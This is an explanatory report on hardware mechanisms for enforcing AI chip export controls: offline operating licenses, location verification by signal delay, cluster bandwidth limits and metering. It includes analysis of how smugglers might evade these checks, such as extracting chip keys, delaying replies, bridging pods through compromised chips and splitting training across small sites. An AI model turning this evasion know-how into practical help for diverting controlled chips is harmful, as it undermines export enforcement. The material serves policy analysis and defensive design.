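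Intel has since abandoned Intel On Demand. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative* reports that Intel archived the repository in November 2025 and removed most of the program's documents from its website. The article suggests that Intel no longer considered the program a priority and does not mention a security failure, so the program remains useful evidence that the engineering is possible. It was never strong evidence that such a license would survive a determined attack, because a customer who declined to pay still had a working processor and so had less reason to break the license than a smuggler whose unlicensed accelerator would be almost useless.

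Rohlf draws a closer comparison, to digital rights management (DRM), which publishers use to control copies of films and games after selling them. DRM also has to work on equipment owned by the person it restricts.

In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, and the startup Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorized use of an AI model (CNAS 2024). It was a small demonstration, meant to show that the cryptography could work.

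The January report estimates chipmakers could probably close the functional gaps with "moderate development effort", but it treats protection against tampering as a much harder problem. Ansari similarly rates a licensing system based on existing commercial security features as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari judges that a version that could resist a government with physical access to the chips still requires research and development.

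### Petrie's firmware design and the chips already sold

In 2024 Petrie worked out the simplest version of offline licensing that might run on existing chips. The firmware checks the license, so the design needs no new hardware if the chip already has firmware verification, rollback protection and permanent memory that an owner cannot easily alter. Petrie concluded from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 has all three.

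Petrie thought engineers could produce a proof of concept in about three months and a more robust version in six, with deployment possible within a year. These were rough guesses without access to the details of Nvidia's chips. Petrie was optimistic partly because Nvidia had limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards in 2021. Petrie judged that task harder because Nvidia had to distinguish mining from other work, whereas a license check can block all work.

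Secure memory may limit how many licenses a chip can use. If a chip blows a fuse for each license, it will eventually run out, and Petrie guessed that only tens or hundreds of fuses might be available. Weekly licenses for five years would use 260. Larger licenses would make the fuses last longer, but the regulator would have to wait longer to stop a chip. They would also waste more, because in this design a chip loses its unused allowance whenever it powers off. For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie's alternative is to exchange a nonce at every start, which requires no permanent record of old licenses.

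In Petrie's design, the regulator does not have independent control of the chip. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware file, which the manufacturer signs, so the manufacturer could remove the license check. Anyone who steals the manufacturer's signing key, or persuades an employee to misuse it, can also produce firmware that appears genuine but has no license check.

Nvidia could load licensing firmware onto new H100s at the factory and raise the rollback counter before shipping them, but the owners of chips already sold would have to install the firmware themselves. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. The chip could then send an attestation to prove that its owner had installed the firmware and raised the counter.

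Such pressure might work on a cloud company in Malaysia that wants to keep buying from Nvidia. It would not work on a smuggler whose H100s are already in China and who has no reason to install an update that could disable them. Chips that smugglers have already diverted probably can't be brought under control. The January report's more modest short-term proposal would put an early form of license on chips that the government already plans to let companies export to places with a high risk of diversion.

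Newer chips will gradually outnumber the old ones. Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that rate continued and every chip made after a certain date had a license check, older chips would provide half of the total after ten months and about 4 percent after four years, though they could still do as much work as before.

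### Thousands of security blocks in one chip

A single security module gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which Petrie published in September 2025, instead proposes thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential chip function, such as addition or data routing. The attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

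Every block generates its own nonces and checks its own licenses. Its allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid license, and falls by one with each operation the block permits. When the allowance is zero, the block permits no operations. A fault in any part of the chip can spoil the whole calculation, so a few blocked circuits are enough to make the chip useless.

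Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. The random-number generator takes only about 70. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. By Petrie's figures, then, the blocks would take little space from the computing cores, which was Rohlf's concern about on-chip security features.

Reusing a license would be practically impossible. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewing each block's license twice a day for five years, would use fewer than four trillion of them. The chance that a new nonce would match any earlier one is about 1 in 10^26.

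The main design also stores no secrets on the chip. The blocks need only the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer builds into the circuit, so an attacker who reads every part of the chip learns nothing that would help forge a license.

Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block, so that a breakthrough against one would leave the others working. Some could number their licenses with one-way memory instead of using random numbers, which would take about 2,000 bits for five years of daily renewals. Others could avoid cryptography. The factory would write 10,000 secret bits into the block and give the issuer a copy. For each license, the block would pick 50 positions at random, and the issuer would have to supply the bits at those positions. After 100 licenses, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits for the next license.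 That would take around 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

Nobody has shown that the design works in an AI accelerator. Ansari puts embedded off-switches in the category "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Although the blocks use few transistors, Petrie acknowledges that adding thousands of them could complicate the physical layout, and that leading accelerator companies would have to put substantial effort into integrating them. The blocks are part of the silicon, so they cannot be added to existing chips.

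### Whether a license amounts to a kill switch

Buyers worry that an American license would act as a kill switch, letting Washington remotely disable their data centers during a political dispute. Nvidia has publicly rejected kill switches. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri reply in the December paper that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability", and that they do not advocate one. They say a license can control access in a way the user can predict.

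The issuer cannot cancel a license the chip has already accepted, but refusing to renew it has much the same effect, which is partly why supporters value licensing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing "a controllable pause button" that would let governments or international bodies halt AI development on hardware already in use. Petrie's 2024 paper recommends choosing the number of licenses so that regulators can still stop chips in an emergency.

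In practice, the distinction CNAS draws depends on the delay. With the 87-day license, an issuer that turned hostile might need almost three months to stop a busy chip, which would give the chip's owner time to negotiate, go to court or move important work elsewhere. With daily licenses, the owner would have less than a day, and the distinction would mean very little.

The choice between serial numbers and nonces also affects how soon a refusal to issue a new license takes effect. Owners can keep serial-numbered licenses in reserve. In the embedded design, they cannot stockpile licenses for later starts, because the chip generates new nonces and resets its allowance to zero every time it powers on. This makes the design harder to cheat but also more like a kill switch, since a refusal would take effect at the next restart even if the previous license had allowed weeks of further use.

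CNAS could support its position with specific limits on the issuer, such as a minimum license length and published grounds for refusing renewal. The December paper offers one possible safeguard, which is to require several parties, including both governments and companies, to agree before a license is created. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, on the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees proposed by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, describes a similar arrangement for setting and updating the rules a chip enforces. Cryptography would ensure that only agreed restrictions take effect.

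How much this protects a buyer depends on the number of signatures required. If a license needs *k* signatures from *n* possible signers, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it by refusing. With nine signers, requiring all nine signatures makes forgery very difficult but lets any one government shut off the chips. Under the two-thirds rule that Petrie mentions as a possibility, six signatures are enough and it takes four refusals to block a license. A buyer worried about the United States would want something like the two-thirds rule, with signers who are unlikely to follow Washington's lead.

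Ansari rates multi-party control as speculative and notes that no prototype exists. Its designers would have to decide who signs, how signers manage their keys, and what happens if one fails to respond. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states will not accept a foreign authority with that much leverage over them. Shared signing might overcome this objection, but the United States would have to give up some of the control that makes licensing attractive for enforcing its export rules.

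### Locking out honest owners

Even a well-intentioned issuer could stop legitimate work by mistake. In a training cluster, one locked chip can hold up all the others until the operator replaces it or restarts the run from a saved copy. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips and one renewal in a million fails. With 87-day licenses, a renewal would fail about every two and a half years. With daily licenses, one would fail about every ten days. If each chip had a thousand blocks that renewed separately every day, about a hundred renewals would fail each day at the same failure rate. The embedded design therefore needs a far more reliable renewal process than a single security module does.

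Operators already cope with broken chips, so isolated lockouts might be tolerable. A failure at the issuer would be much worse because it could affect every chip at once. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that engineers have time to repair a broken connection. He also recommends emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage devices. In the embedded design, long-lasting licenses do not help after a power cut, because every allowance returns to zero. The data center would need new licenses before it could do any work, possibly while its network was still down. At Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, the requests from a 100,000-chip cluster would total about a gigabyte. That fits easily on a storage device, but operators of disconnected data centers may not like sending out that much random-looking data, which could conceal stolen information.

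Anyone who stole the issuer's private keys could produce unlimited licenses, and anyone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several locations, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key. Each extra party makes theft harder, but requiring too many could delay an urgent renewal.

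A less severe penalty would reduce the damage from all these failures. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticizes full-chip kill switches as too drastic, because some threats do not require a complete halt and a shutdown disrupts other work on the same system. It proposes continuous control of a chip's speed instead. With this approach, an expired license could slow the chip in stages over several weeks, which would give an honest owner time to correct a mistake before losing much work but would give a smuggler the same extra time.

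## Verifying where a chip is

CNAS considers a location check, which could accompany an operating license, one of the easier mechanisms to build. The December 2024 paper cites country-level location verification as an example of a mechanism that companies could implement immediately, and recommends more research on mechanisms for higher-stakes uses. To help against smuggling, the check only has to show that a chip is outside China, not which building it is in.

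### Why GPS is not enough

A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals, which are too weak to get through the walls of a data center, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. An operator could run a cable from a rooftop antenna, but the chip would then calculate its position from whatever signal the operator sent down the cable.

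GPS signals can be faked, which is a serious weakness when the operator may be the smuggler. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) puts the cost of faking them at as little as $200. A chip in Shenzhen could receive the signals it would get in Kuala Lumpur and report the wrong city, even if no one had tampered with the chip itself.

Another approach uses a chip's surroundings, such as nearby Wi-Fi routers, cell towers or its internet address. It relies on insecure public infrastructure, and picking up radio signals would typically require an antenna on the chip. Brass and Aarne think that GPS and network surroundings are probably good enough for a company that is very worried about getting caught, but not for anyone with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat. They compare both with timing a signal's journey to the chip and back:

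| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 m | Cheap to fake and unreliable indoors |
| Network surroundings | 50 to 500 m in most cities | Depends on insecure public infrastructure |
| Signal delay | 10 to 1,000 km | Needs a network of secure servers |

Signal delay gives the least precise location, but Brass and Aarne prefer it because it is much harder to fake and probably needs no new hardware.

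### How a delay check works

The check needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. It then takes four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives, and uses the chip's public key to check the signature.
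4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

As in remote attestation, the random challenge and the signature show that the reply is new and came from that chip. The message must therefore have reached the chip and come back within the measured time. That sets a limit on the distance:

d ≤ v(T − p) / 2

Here *d* is the distance from the server to the chip, *T* is the round-trip time, *p* is the chip's known processing time, and *v* is the signal's speed. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice.

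Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fiber. *AI Compute Governance*, which explains CNAS's version of the check, uses the vacuum speed to set the longest acceptable round-trip time. This is the safer choice because radio waves travel through air at almost the vacuum speed, and a well-funded smuggler could build a radio link.

Suppose a server in Singapore challenges a chip in Malaysia, and the round trip takes 8 ms after subtracting the processing time. At the speed of light in fiber, the chip is at most

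200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 km

from Singapore. At the vacuum speed, the limit is 1,200 km. The island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and the Chinese mainland is farther away, so the chip cannot be in either.

The same reply does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because the area within 800 km of Singapore also includes much of Sumatra and part of southern Thailand. Servers in other cities could narrow the area, because each reply gives a circle around one server and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

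Every millisecond of error in the processing time *p* changes the distance limit by 100 km at fiber speed, or 150 km at vacuum speed. If the server subtracts 5 ms for signing but a smuggler makes the chip sign in 1 ms, the smuggler gains 4 ms of travel time, enough to hide 600 km at vacuum speed. The regulator should therefore subtract the shortest time in which that model of chip could sign, even if most chips take longer. Subtracting nothing is always safe, but it makes the circle larger.

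### Why delay can only make a chip look farther away

A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal would need 17 ms to get there and back, so the chip could not reply within 8 ms, as in the example. Renting a server in Malaysia to relay the messages would not help, because the server does not have the chip's private key and would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the answer.

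The owner can easily slow a reply down, but this only enlarges the circle and makes it harder to show that the chip is outside China. Congested networks and indirect cables have the same effect. The server can therefore repeat the test and keep the fastest result. If ten replies take between 8 and 30 ms, the server uses the 8 ms reply and ignores the other nine.

This protection weakens if the server converts time into distance using typical internet speeds, as some geolocation methods do to get a more precise answer. IAPS warns that an adversary could then use "dark fiber", private cable capacity that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. The reply would arrive sooner than it would at typical speeds, making the chip look closer than it is. A limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum does not have this problem.

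### Where the margin is thin

The Singapore example works well because the server is near the chip and China is far from both. Suppose a chip is in Jakarta, Indonesia, and the nearest landmark server is in Perth, Australia, about 3,000 km away. Hainan is about 5,600 km from Perth, so the reply must arrive within about 37 ms to rule out Hainan, assuming the signal could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. The round trip between Jakarta and Perth would take 30 ms over a perfectly straight fiber cable. If the cable were 30 percent longer, it would take 39 ms, and an honest owner would fail the check.

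The regulator could use the fiber speed instead, which would raise the limit to 56 ms. The honest owner would then pass comfortably, but the check would no longer rule out a chip in China with a fast radio link. A better solution is to put a server in Jakarta.

If a chip is close to China, the server that verifies its location must be even closer to the chip. Hanoi, for example, is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 1 ms to show that a chip there was on the Vietnamese side, which leaves almost no room for error in the processing time.

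The number of servers needed therefore depends on what the regulator wants to know. Brass and Aarne distinguish locating any chip anywhere, which they consider unsolved in several respects, from the narrower problem of showing that a chip is outside a restricted country. They recommend adding a solution for the narrower problem as soon as possible.

### What the checks would cost

Brass and Aarne estimate that a software-only system against smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a second IAPS estimate that verification would need 100 to 500 new servers, each costing roughly $25,000 per year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which exceeds the first estimate for several years.

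Differences in scope might explain some of the gap. At $25,000 per server per year, $1 million would pay for ten servers for four years, which might cover a few countries with a high risk of diversion but not every major data center region. Transformer also describes the lower figure as the cost of rolling out a firmware update, excluding the servers.

Even the highest of these figures is small next to the price of the chips. If 500 servers checked a million chips, the cost would be $12.50 per chip per year. The H100s in the Malaysian smuggling case described earlier sold for about $50,000 each. But none of these estimates includes the staff needed to investigate chips that fail the check, who could easily cost more than the servers.

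### Demonstrations and Nvidia's own software

Transformer reports that researchers have successfully run the check on Nvidia's H100. The landmark servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, which suggests that a regulator could rent many of the servers it needs. The article does not say how precisely the test located the chips or whether anyone tried to cheat. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that existing chips can do the signing, but not that the system would catch smugglers.

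Petrie, an expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors already contain the necessary key. The same article includes an IAPS estimate that implementation could take as little as six months. The article also discloses that the Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

Nvidia then built a similar feature. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) carried a Reuters report that the company had privately demonstrated location verification as an optional software update. It uses the chips' confidential-computing functions, the same family of features as the trusted execution environment. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* adds that the software estimates a chip's country from attestation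 data and from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. CNAS had proposed a check based on the same two elements a year earlier. The feature was to be available first on the newer Blackwell chips.

Nvidia announced the product that month as Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor their chips across several data centers. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked again in October 2026, Nvidia replied that investigators had found only "insignificant diversion" of American products. That answer is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power.

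Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with him.

In an interview published by MIT Technology Review on November 12, 2026, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could meet the bill's location requirements, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called the requirements "potentially infeasible" that March.

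The original article's headline, reproduced in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), is that Nvidia "privately confirmed" it could track chips, which is stronger than the evidence. The account comes from one lawmaker, Foster, who is promoting a bill. He said that Nvidia "never put anything in writing", and the company did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster also did not ask why Nvidia had not adopted tracking voluntarily.

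Foster's account is still plausible, because a company that sells software for estimating which country a chip is in can hardly consider the task impossible. It is harder to know whether the software would work if the customer wanted it to fail. Smugglers could avoid an optional tool by not installing it.

Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026), an article on a small technology site, reported on December 2 that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers. If the report is right, it would become a reason to investigate when one of those customers' chips sends no tracking data. When the software is optional, missing data usually means only that the customer did not install it.

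### CSET's assessment

The most thorough assessment of location checks is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, who are outside the small group of researchers behind the CNAS and RAND papers. Feldgoise explained the method to Tavenner in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

The CSET researchers considered five kinds of verification: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. For geolocation, they compared GPS, network surroundings and delay checks, which they call ping-based location verification. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

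Only delay checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. A GPS position accurate to three meters is useless if the owner can falsify it. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that a dishonest owner could use AI to fake a video feed.

The CSET team compared the two remaining methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modeling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario. The result is strong because it does not depend on which scenario is most likely, though it does depend on the assumptions that all the scenarios share.

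The result also makes sense because a landmark server can test another thousand chips for almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel to every new site. Still, an inspector finding an empty rack is much better evidence than a server getting no reply. CSET recommends combining delay checks with a small number of physical inspections.

The report also recommends that BIS begin by letting each company choose its own form of verification, so that industry can develop and test several. After a trial period, BIS could require the best of them or keep letting companies choose. Tavenner's interview adds that any method a company chooses should meet all four criteria, which for now means a delay check or an inspection.

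CSET wants one organization to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and for reporting when it is somewhere else. That could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence would not meet this third-party condition if Nvidia kept running the servers, because Nvidia would be checking on customers it profits from.

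CSET is cautiously positive about location verification. It finds that verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by producing leads for investigators and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. CSET also warns that the mechanisms have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It is less optimistic than Brass and Aarne, who write that delay checks could be "invaluable" to the authorities.

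### Copied keys

A delay check locates a chip's private key, so it locates the chip only if the key is still inside it. If a smuggler extracts the key and copies it to an ordinary computer in Malaysia, that computer can answer every challenge quickly and correctly while the chip runs in China. The same computer could answer for thousands of chips.

Since each chip has a different key, smuggling 2,400 chips this way would normally require 2,400 extractions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how hard each extraction is. Spending $5,000 per key would add 10 percent to the cost of a $50,000 chip, which many smugglers would probably accept. Far fewer would try if each attempt risked destroying the chip. Location verification therefore depends heavily on how well chipmakers can protect the keys, which is part of the wider problem of tampering.

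In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware rather than by stored keys. Their proof of concept recognized GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests, but a national system would have to distinguish far more chips. If it checked a million chips and misidentified one in 10,000, it would produce 100 errors in every round.

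Avellar suggests starting with delay checks and sending inspectors, or asking for video, when something looks wrong. This would save money, but it would miss a successfully copied key, because a computer with a copied key replies normally. To catch these cases, BIS would also need to inspect a random sample of the sites that pass.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip may fail to respond because it is in China and its owner has disconnected it. It may also be broken, switched off, stored in a warehouse or behind a misconfigured firewall. The landmark server can't distinguish between these cases because it gets no response in any of them.

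Avellar points out that delay checks provide little information during shipping and storage, before the chips are installed. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to the mainland. They were held up because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, so this was not necessarily smuggling, but a landmark server could not have found any of those chips while they were in their boxes.

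Air-gapped data centers, which operators keep off outside networks, have this problem permanently. An operator can carry a license into such a building on a memory stick, as the previous section described, but a timed challenge can't be delivered this way, because the time spent carrying out the signed reply makes the delay useless for estimating distance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, proposes periodic on-site audits for these data centers.

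Machines inside an isolated building could also check on one another. A speaker in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes servers that regularly confirm their neighbors are still there, so a thief would have to move the whole group. This might expose someone who removed a few chips to sell, but it would have done little in the Malaysian case, where the smugglers moved the entire installation.

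A delay check would have done better in that case, provided the keys were secure and the buyer had to keep the chips connected. The chips would have passed while they were in the Malaysian data center in case Nvidia inspected them. A few weeks later, about 2,400 chips belonging to one new company would have stopped responding at the same time. That is much more suspicious than the same number of scattered failures, and investigators would have learned of it within days. They might still have been too late to stop the shipment, but they could have stopped the next sale to the same broker.

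Most failures would be less obvious. Suppose a system monitors a million chips, and 1 percent fail the location check in a given month for innocent reasons, causing 10,000 false alarms. If smugglers divert 5,000 chips in the same month and all of them fail, only one alarm in three is real. Grouping the failures by owner and site would help, but BIS would still need people to follow up on them.

### Resale

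An exported chip may legitimately change hands several times. The original seller might know that it sold a chip to a company in Malaysia but not that that company later resold it to one in Thailand. A reply from Thailand could then mean an ordinary resale, an unreported one or the first stage of diversion to China.

To tell these apart, the regulator needs a current record of where each chip should be. Brass and Aarne support a central registry of each chip's serial number, buyer and intended location. They compare this to the registers that mobile networks use to block stolen phones. Blocking works better on phones, though, because a stolen phone is of little use without a network, whereas a smuggled accelerator can train models without connecting to the internet.

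CSET's plan to give one organization responsibility for each chip deals with the same problem. If responsibility passed to every new owner, a smuggler could make the record useless by selling the chip to a shell company that never reported anything. A central organization would keep the chip on its list and have a duty to notice when it disappears. The buyer must still report each resale, or the organization will keep checking the chip against an old address.

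Location checks could also reveal an unreported move. If a chip normally responds in 8 ms and begins to take 20 ms, someone may have moved it. Brass and Aarne note that a change in the data center's network connection could also cause the delay, so they treat a slower response only as a reason to investigate further.

### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

Even a perfect location check would not detect remote access, because a rented chip stays in its approved data center. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls renting through cloud companies a "path of least resistance" for firms trying to get around limits on physical exports.

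Critics of location tracking often make a similar point. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore. An American firm might be using it to serve cloud customers in the region, or a middleman linked to China might be using it to train models. The article is right that location does not distinguish the two. Its claim that tracking is "simply not feasible at scale" is less convincing, because it refers to real-time tracking. CNAS asks only for an occasional check that a chip is outside China, and Nvidia already sells software that estimates a chip's country.

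Better location checks may increase demand for rented chips, since they would make smuggling more expensive without affecting renting. That could still be an improvement for Washington, because renting preserves options that are lost once the chips are in China. BIS can question the cloud company and impose conditions on it, since the company has a legal identity and usually wants to buy more American chips, and the company can cut off a customer.

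BIS needs information about customers to enforce its November 2026 rule on remote computing, and a delay check does not provide it. Avellar recommends automatically searching corporate records for hidden owners and comparing customers' stated plans with public information about their business. Shell companies can defeat these checks too, although a company that rents thousands of chips for months leaves more of a record than one that buys them once and disappears.

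### What a failed check proves

In a delay check, a fast, correctly signed reply proves that the chip's key is within a certain distance of the server. A slow reply shows only that the key could be farther away, and a missing reply shows nothing about location, so neither proves that the chip is in China.

In principle, a landmark server in China could prove that a chip was there by getting a very fast reply from it. A careless owner might let the chip reply that quickly, but a smuggler who understood the system would delay the reply or ignore the challenge, so this is not a reliable way to catch professional smugglers.

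A failed check should therefore start an inquiry. The organization running the system would repeat the test, preferably from a closer server, and then ask the owner for an explanation. An owner with broken or stored chips could show them to an inspector. If an owner could not account for hundreds of chips, BIS would have grounds to investigate the company, look for links to other buyers and delay its future purchases. Avellar likewise describes these mechanisms as ways to detect violations that do not enforce compliance on their own.

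BIS would struggle to do all this with its present staff. Avellar writes that the Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but that even this would not close the gap in its resources. One option in the report is for accredited private auditors to carry out inspections. No accreditation system exists yet, and BIS would have to ensure that auditors did not depend too heavily on the companies they inspected.

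A harsher approach would disable a chip automatically when its location could not be confirmed. Brass and Aarne call this "region locking" and suggest a milder form could restrict only some functions, such as the speed of the chip's connections, until the owner explained the failure. Foster (2025) wants to go in this direction, and in a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, combined circuits that prove a chip's location with time-limited licenses. According to Bot Mutiny, Foster now plans a bill for next year that would require a valid license before an advanced GPU could connect.

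Linking the two would fix the main weakness of a delay check, because a smuggler could no longer avoid it by keeping the chip offline. It would also make mistakes much more harmful. In the earlier example, 10,000 legitimate chips fail the check in a month. A system that only reports failures would trigger 10,000 inquiries, but with automatic locking, any of those chips still in use could stop working. A damaged undersea cable could slow replies from a whole country just when its data centers needed new licenses. A workable system would need both the multi-day licenses that Petrie recommends and a way for an on-site inspector to confirm a chip's location when the delay check could not.

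## Limiting cluster size and measuring computation

An operating license or a location check applies to one chip at a time, but the largest models are trained on thousands of chips working together. CNAS also proposes two measures aimed at these clusters. A bandwidth limit would make it hard to combine many chips into one large cluster, and metering would give a trustworthy count of the computation the chips had done.

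### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually combine several ways of dividing a training run. In data parallelism, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different data. After every step, the groups average their gradients, which are the corrections to the model's parameters (its internal numbers), so that all the copies stay identical. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each group's gradients take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a full run takes many thousands of steps.

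In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single multiplication, so they must exchange partial results many times within each step. Developers therefore keep this work inside a pod, a group of chips joined by especially fast links. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, cites as examples a server with eight H100s and a rack with 72 GPUs from Nvidia's newer GB200 series. Larger pods can train larger models, but *InfinitePOD* (2025) points out that the cost of the switches rises faster than the number of chips.

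### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

A bandwidth limit slows a pod's links to everything outside it and leaves the links inside at full speed. In RAND's version, called the fixed set, the manufacturer authorizes a particular group of chips to exchange data at high speed. Ansari traces one proposed limit, less than 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) outside the pod, to BIS's 2023 request for comment. Links in modern data centers commonly run at 50 GB/s or more.

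CNAS wants an adjustable limit, and in the December 2024 paper Fist, Burga and Chilukuri cite two possible designs:

- **A list of approved peers.** When two chips connect, they exchange identity numbers. If one chip is not on the other's list, the connection slows down or fails. The exporter can update the list.
- **A device count.** The chips count the devices on the fast network, such as Nvidia's NVLink. If there are too many, the chips slow down, shut off or lose features that are useful for training.

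The list needs regular maintenance because chips break. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, hardware failed about once per 50,000 hours of GPU time. At that rate, a pod of 256 chips would have a failure about every eight days, and it would need a new list whenever a chip was replaced.

A more basic weakness is that a count of NVLink devices could miss most of a large cluster, since large clusters typically use NVLink within a pod and a different network between pods. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a server or switch generally has information only about the equipment directly attached to it. Cluster management software has information about more of the cluster, but the operator controls that software.

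To limit cluster size, CNAS suggests encrypting all the data that leaves a chip and giving the decryption keys only to a permitted number of other chips. A regulator could raise or lower that number. The H100 already has circuits for encrypting traffic on its PCIe connection, which links it to the rest of the server, but NVLink would probably need similar circuits. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to add them, since encrypted links would also protect a customer's model from theft.

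An owner might get around the limit by sending data through the server's main processor, though this would be slower. A more serious possibility is that the owner could compromise a few chips and use them as bridges between pods. Since each pod can average its own gradients first, the bridges would only need to carry the averages. A smuggler trying to defeat an operating license, by contrast, must usually break every chip. Ansari rates bandwidth limits built into chips as speculative, and those enforced by outside networking equipment as near-term.

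### A worked example

Suppose a limit allows pods of 256 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one pod performs

256 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 8 × 10^23 operations.

A run of 10^26 operations in the same time needs about 32,000 chips, or 125 pods. One pod working alone would take 31 years.

How well the limit works depends on whether the 1 GB/s applies to each chip or the whole pod. Suppose the 125 pods train a model with 100 billion parameters, and each pod processes 250,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per step. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a pod computes each step in 1.5 seconds. It must then send 200 gigabytes of gradients. If all its chips share 1 GB/s, this takes 200 seconds, and the 125 pods together finish no sooner than one pod would alone. If each chip has its own 1 GB/s, sending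 the gradients takes 0.8 seconds, and the run is at most about 50 percent slower. A limit for each chip would therefore do little to stop even ordinary data parallelism.

### Training over slow connections

Newer training methods weaken the stricter version too. In 2023, Google researchers introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups share their results, and developers can compress what they share. In the example, sharing every 20 steps with 150-fold compression would mean sending 1.3 GB after every 30 seconds of computation. Even if the whole pod had only 1 GB/s of bandwidth, the chips would spend about 4 percent of their time waiting. The method also makes learning less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

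Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated how large that price is. The scenario is a developer hiding from a treaty that requires registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The developer splits the hardware among many small sites, connects them through ordinary internet service at 100 megabits a second, and trains for up to 740 days. Rahman's simulator finds the cheapest arrangement for each target:

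| Target (operations) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent computation in an ordinary cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

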